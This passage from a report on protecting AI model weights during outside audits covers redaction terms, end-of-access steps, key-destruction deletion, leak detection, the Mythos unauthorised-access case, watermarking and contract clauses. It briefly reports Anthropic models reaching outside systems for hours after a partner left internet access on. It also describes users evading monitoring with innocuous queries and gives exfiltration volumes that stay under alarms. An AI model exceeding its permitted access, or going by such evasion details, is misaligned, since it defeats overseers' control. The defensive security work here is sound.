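Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither answer directly contradicts the report. Anthropic was describing its current talks, which had reportedly shifted by 8 October,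 and it confirmed that it wanted approval rights over new firms' reports.

The disagreement is hard to resolve because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI redacted some context about how the main model involved had been trained and used. The redacted context could help competitors as well as anyone trying to understand why the model behaved as it did.

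Evaluators also have a reason to hold back even when nobody censors them. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that companies have leverage because they control the access evaluators depend on. METR writes that it worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report, though it stands by its conclusions.

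Anthropic announced new terms on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these in public without revealing what they cover. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the permitted grounds cover much the same material that Anthropic already keeps from its evaluators, such as customer data. Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators:

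| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval; redactions that the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November partly do the same. Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

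These terms build on a practice METR had already used, in which a reviewer reads the unredacted text and tells the public whether the missing parts matter. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on whether its model Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and judged the redactions against four criteria. For a later risk report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version that included five passages missing from the public one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a similar statement about redactions for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together.

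Readers still have to trust the reviewer, and a reviewer who objects in public can't show them why. For the 2 TB audit, the agreement should let the auditor publish without approval and give the developer a fixed period, such as ten working days, to request redactions on listed grounds. The auditor would replace each redacted passage with its hash and put the full text in the neutral store. A court or regulator that later obtained the text could use the hash to confirm that it was the passage removed at the developer's request.

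## Ending access and responding to a leak

When the four-week audit of the 2 TB model ends, encrypted copies remain in the developer's outgoing store, in the auditor's receiving store and on the test machines' disks. A readable copy remains in the test machines' memory, and the accounts, keys and network routes still work. Anything the parties fail to shut down is a case of access persistence. Forgotten accounts are especially useful to an attacker because they have no regular user to notice a strange login.

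### The closing procedure

The auditor first sends out its last logs and findings, since it can't repeat a test afterwards. The parties then take eight steps:

1. *Expire the credentials.* The auditor deletes the coordinator's role in its cloud account. Both sides cancel every login, link and token for the audit, along with any open sessions.
2. *Close the routes.* The two transfer zones shut the connection between them and delete each other's addresses from their allowlists.
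3. *Withdraw the keys.* The key service removes the program and the rented machines from its approved lists, so that they can't request the data key again.
4. *Stop the machines.* A TEE that already has the key keeps it until it shuts down. The cloud provider therefore switches off both servers and clears the GPUs' memory.
5. *Delete the copies.* Each party deletes its encrypted files, working copies and backups, and the custodians destroy the key that opens them.
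6. *Return or destroy any drives.* Staff check the serial numbers against the custody record. (The example used a network link, so it has none.)
7. *Reconcile the list.* The developer compares its list of copies with the receipts, the storage logs and the record of key releases. If the key went to three machines and the list has two, nobody should sign yet.
8. *Sign the closing record.* It contains the hash of the manifest, the time at which each copy ended, and any exceptions.

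The developer's own servers need the same treatment, because the auditor also worked there on a scratch copy of the helpful-only version. Hurel and colleagues rate access to a model's tools and outside connections "High" for access persistence, since a backdoor in a connected tool could let an attacker return. The developer should therefore remove the auditor's tools as well as the auditor's accounts.

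Access should also end without anyone having to remember to revoke it. The approved program can be set to stop on a date both sides agreed in advance. Because the provider controls the machine's clock, the program should get signed timestamps from an outside source. Requiring the developer's permission each day would let the developer stop an audit that was going badly for it, though the developer might prefer that arrangement.

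### Deletion by destroying the key

Deleting a file often removes only the record of where it is on the disk. Overwriting it is unreliable on solid-state drives, which write new data to fresh cells and may leave the old data intact. Cloud storage adds backups that the customer can't inspect.

If every stored copy is encrypted with the same 32-byte data key, destroying that key makes them all unreadable, including forgotten backups.

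Finding every copy of the key is the hard part. Each set of encrypted files includes a wrapped copy, which the custodians' private master key can open. The custodians should therefore create a new master key pair for each audit and destroy the private key when the audit ends. At least two of the three custodians have to destroy their shares, and all three should, in case one secretly keeps a share. They also have to erase any backup of the hardware that combined the shares. The developer loses nothing, because its original weights don't depend on this key.

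The method fails if somebody copied the data key or saved the decrypted weights beforehand. NIST's guidelines on erasing storage warn against relying on it if a drive previously held the data unencrypted or copies of the key may survive. A program can unintentionally leave a readable copy by storing decrypted chunks on an ordinary disk to make restarts faster.

### What a deletion certificate proves

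A deletion certificate is a signed statement that lists the copies someone deleted, with the method and the time. When an auditor signs one, it proves that the auditor made the statement, and it supports a legal claim if the statement was false. It can't prove that no other copy exists. A dishonest auditor that kept a copy would sign the same certificate, and so would an honest auditor that didn't know about a break-in.

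A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces doubt about whether a hidden copy remains, because the data key went only to registered chips running a program that both sides had reviewed. A hidden copy could then come only from a flaw in that program, an attack on the hardware, or data smuggled out in the results.

The provider's traffic counters limit the last possibility. If the machines sent out 2.3 GB during the audit, that is about 0.1% of the full model, or 1% of the 250 GB compressed version. This doesn't prove that nothing leaked, because a technician with a physical probe on the GPUs' memory would leave no trace in the counters or in the certificate.

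### Signs of trouble

| Sign | Where it shows | What would be suspicious in the 2 TB audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected volume | The cloud provider's traffic counters | Much more than the 70 MB or so of logs that leave on a normal day |
| New destination | Firewall and name-lookup logs | Any address that is not on the allowlist |
| Repeated downloads | The outgoing store's access log | A second full read of the 31,250 chunks |
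| Use after expiry | Sign-in and token logs | Any attempt, including a failed one |
| Key request from an unknown machine | The key service's log | A chip that the provider did not register for this audit |

The volume alarm has to be set well below the traffic cap. At 0.1 megabits per second, the test machines could send out 1.08 GB a day, 15 times the normal amount, without exceeding the cap. With an alarm at 150 MB a day, a thief could still take about 80 MB a day without triggering it, or 2.2 GB over the four weeks.

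A refused login with an expired credential deserves attention because it means someone still has the credential and is trying to use it.

The developer sees the requests for files and keys, the provider sees the traffic, and the auditor sees the activity in its own cloud account. A thief might cause one small oddity in each place, so the three organisations need a shared channel for alerts and a named person at each to answer them at night.

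### The Mythos Preview case

In April 2026, outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its skill at cyberattacks, through a contractor's access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had reached the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

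Citing Bloomberg, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed the model's online location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

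Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments", as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). A week later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), said that three people had gained access and that Anthropic reported revoking it. The bulletin dates the model's limited release to 14 April, while press reports give 7 April, so the group had access for one or two weeks before Bloomberg's story.

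None of these accounts describes a theft of weights. The group queried a model on servers it did not control, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the route. It could also cut off access on a much larger scale. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that on 12 June, after a US government order to cut off foreign nationals, the company disabled commercial access to its Mythos models within hours. A developer cannot cut off access this way once someone has copied the weights to their own disk.

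The case also exposes a weakness in monitoring what users ask. The group kept to simple tasks such as building websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. A filter that looked for cyberattacks would have found nothing, but a check on whether each account had a reason to use Mythos might have caught the group on the first day. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that its own monitoring hadn't detected the group.

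### First actions

If someone steals a credential, any one approver or custodian should block it at once. The security team then cancels the sessions and tokens that came from it, because changing a password doesn't always end them. The team also copies the logs to a separate system and looks for accounts, links or keys that the thief created. In the MOVEit attack, such accounts could survive a rebuild of the server. The team then replaces every other password the thief could have read.

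If a file appears to have been tampered with, the auditor stops the tests and keeps the file as evidence. The auditor then compares its chunks with the manifest to find which ones changed. A single bad chunk may come from a faulty disk, and the outgoing store can send it again. Files that match a validly signed manifest the approvers never approved are a more serious problem, because someone may have stolen the signing key. In either case, the auditor has to repeat every test run since the last successful check.

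If weights leak, the response depends on whether the thief can read them. For an encrypted copy, the custodians destroy the key, as they would for a lost drive. For a readable copy, the first hours might go like this:

1. Cut every outgoing route without waiting for confirmation. A thief with only half of a model's layers doesn't have a working model, so even a late interruption can help.
2. Leave the affected machines switched on but disconnected, because shutting down a TEE destroys the evidence in its memory.
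3. Establish which version leaked, and whether it had its safeguards.
4. Ask websites that host the files to remove them, and inform the authorities.
5. Warn the people whom the model could help to attack.

The last step is urgent for a model that is good at finding software flaws. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed exploit at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022, so software makers would need the warning on the same day.

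These measures do not recover leaked weights. Websites can remove their copies, but file-sharing networks have no owner who can be asked to do the same, as the LLaMA leak showed. The thief can also run the model offline, where the developer cannot update it or add safeguards. The harm decreases only as better models become common and defences improve.

A developer therefore has good reason to make large sacrifices to prevent a leak. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of weights and intellectual property.

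### Marked copies and the Mistral leak

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. The leaked copy was watermarked and quantised, meaning its weights were rounded to save space. Mensch did not say how the watermark worked or whether it had led Mistral to the customer.

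A simple mark could work like this. The developer secretly picks 1,000 parameters and moves each one slightly up or down, in a different random pattern for every recipient. If a copy appears online, the developer subtracts the original weights and compares the directions with each pattern. A wrong pattern matches about 500 times by chance, with a typical deviation of

$$\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 16$$

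so 900 matches with the auditor's pattern could hardly be a coincidence. Rounding or further training can erase some of the changes. If 80% of them became random, about 600 would still match, which is more than six deviations above chance. Two recipients who compare their copies can do more damage, because they can find the places where the copies differ and scramble them.

A match identifies the copy but not the person who took it. The mark in the auditor's copy would appear if one of the auditor's employees leaked the model, if an intruder stole it from the rented machines, or if someone at the developer had kept the marked version and leaked it. The developer should leave a hash of the mark's pattern with the neutral store before the transfer, so that the developer can't invent a matching pattern afterwards.

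Marking also changes the file's hash, so the auditor can no longer compare its copy directly with the model the developer runs, which matters in the example. The approved program can solve this by undoing the 1,000 changes inside the TEE and reporting only whether the result has the original's hash. The mark is worth adding if the program does this check.

### Contract terms

The audit contract has to cover everyone the auditor brings in. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic, in a filing, blamed a testing partner for leaving internet access on when the partner's instructions said to turn it off. Anthropic's models then reached outside computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Since written instructions are not enough, the contract should require subcontractors to test such settings and show the result. Attackers can also get in through suppliers with no role in testing. Sabah's *Yapay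 zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) reports an October intrusion at Anthropic through outside business software. The company says the intrusion did not reach its weights.

The auditor should need written approval for each subcontractor, bind it to the same security and deletion terms, and answer for its breaches. These duties have to outlast the contract. Hurel and colleagues recommend clauses on data destruction, breach notices and the end of access, but they leave the periods to the parties. These would suit the example:

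| Event | Notice |
|---|---|
| Suspected loss of weights, a key or a credential | By phone within one hour, in writing within 24 hours |
| Suspected leak of logs or personal data | Within 24 hours |
| New subcontractor | Ten working days in advance |
| Departure of a person with access | Before their last day, so that the account closes on time |
| End of the audit | Credentials expire that day; closing record within five working days |

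Legal deadlines are longer. EU data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a leak of personal data to the regulator. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to submit a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights. California's Act allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. These periods start when the developer learns of the incident, so they do little to make an auditor report quickly.

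Even cutting off access within an hour is too slow to stop a copy that takes 27 minutes over a fast link, so the contract should let the developer's systems suspend access automatically. The developer would then have to give its reasons in writing within a day and add the lost time to the audit, so that it couldn't use a false alarm to cut short a test it didn't like.

Compensation after a leak protects the developer less than the right to inspect the auditor's systems before the weights arrive, because a small nonprofit auditor can't pay for a model worth $100 million.
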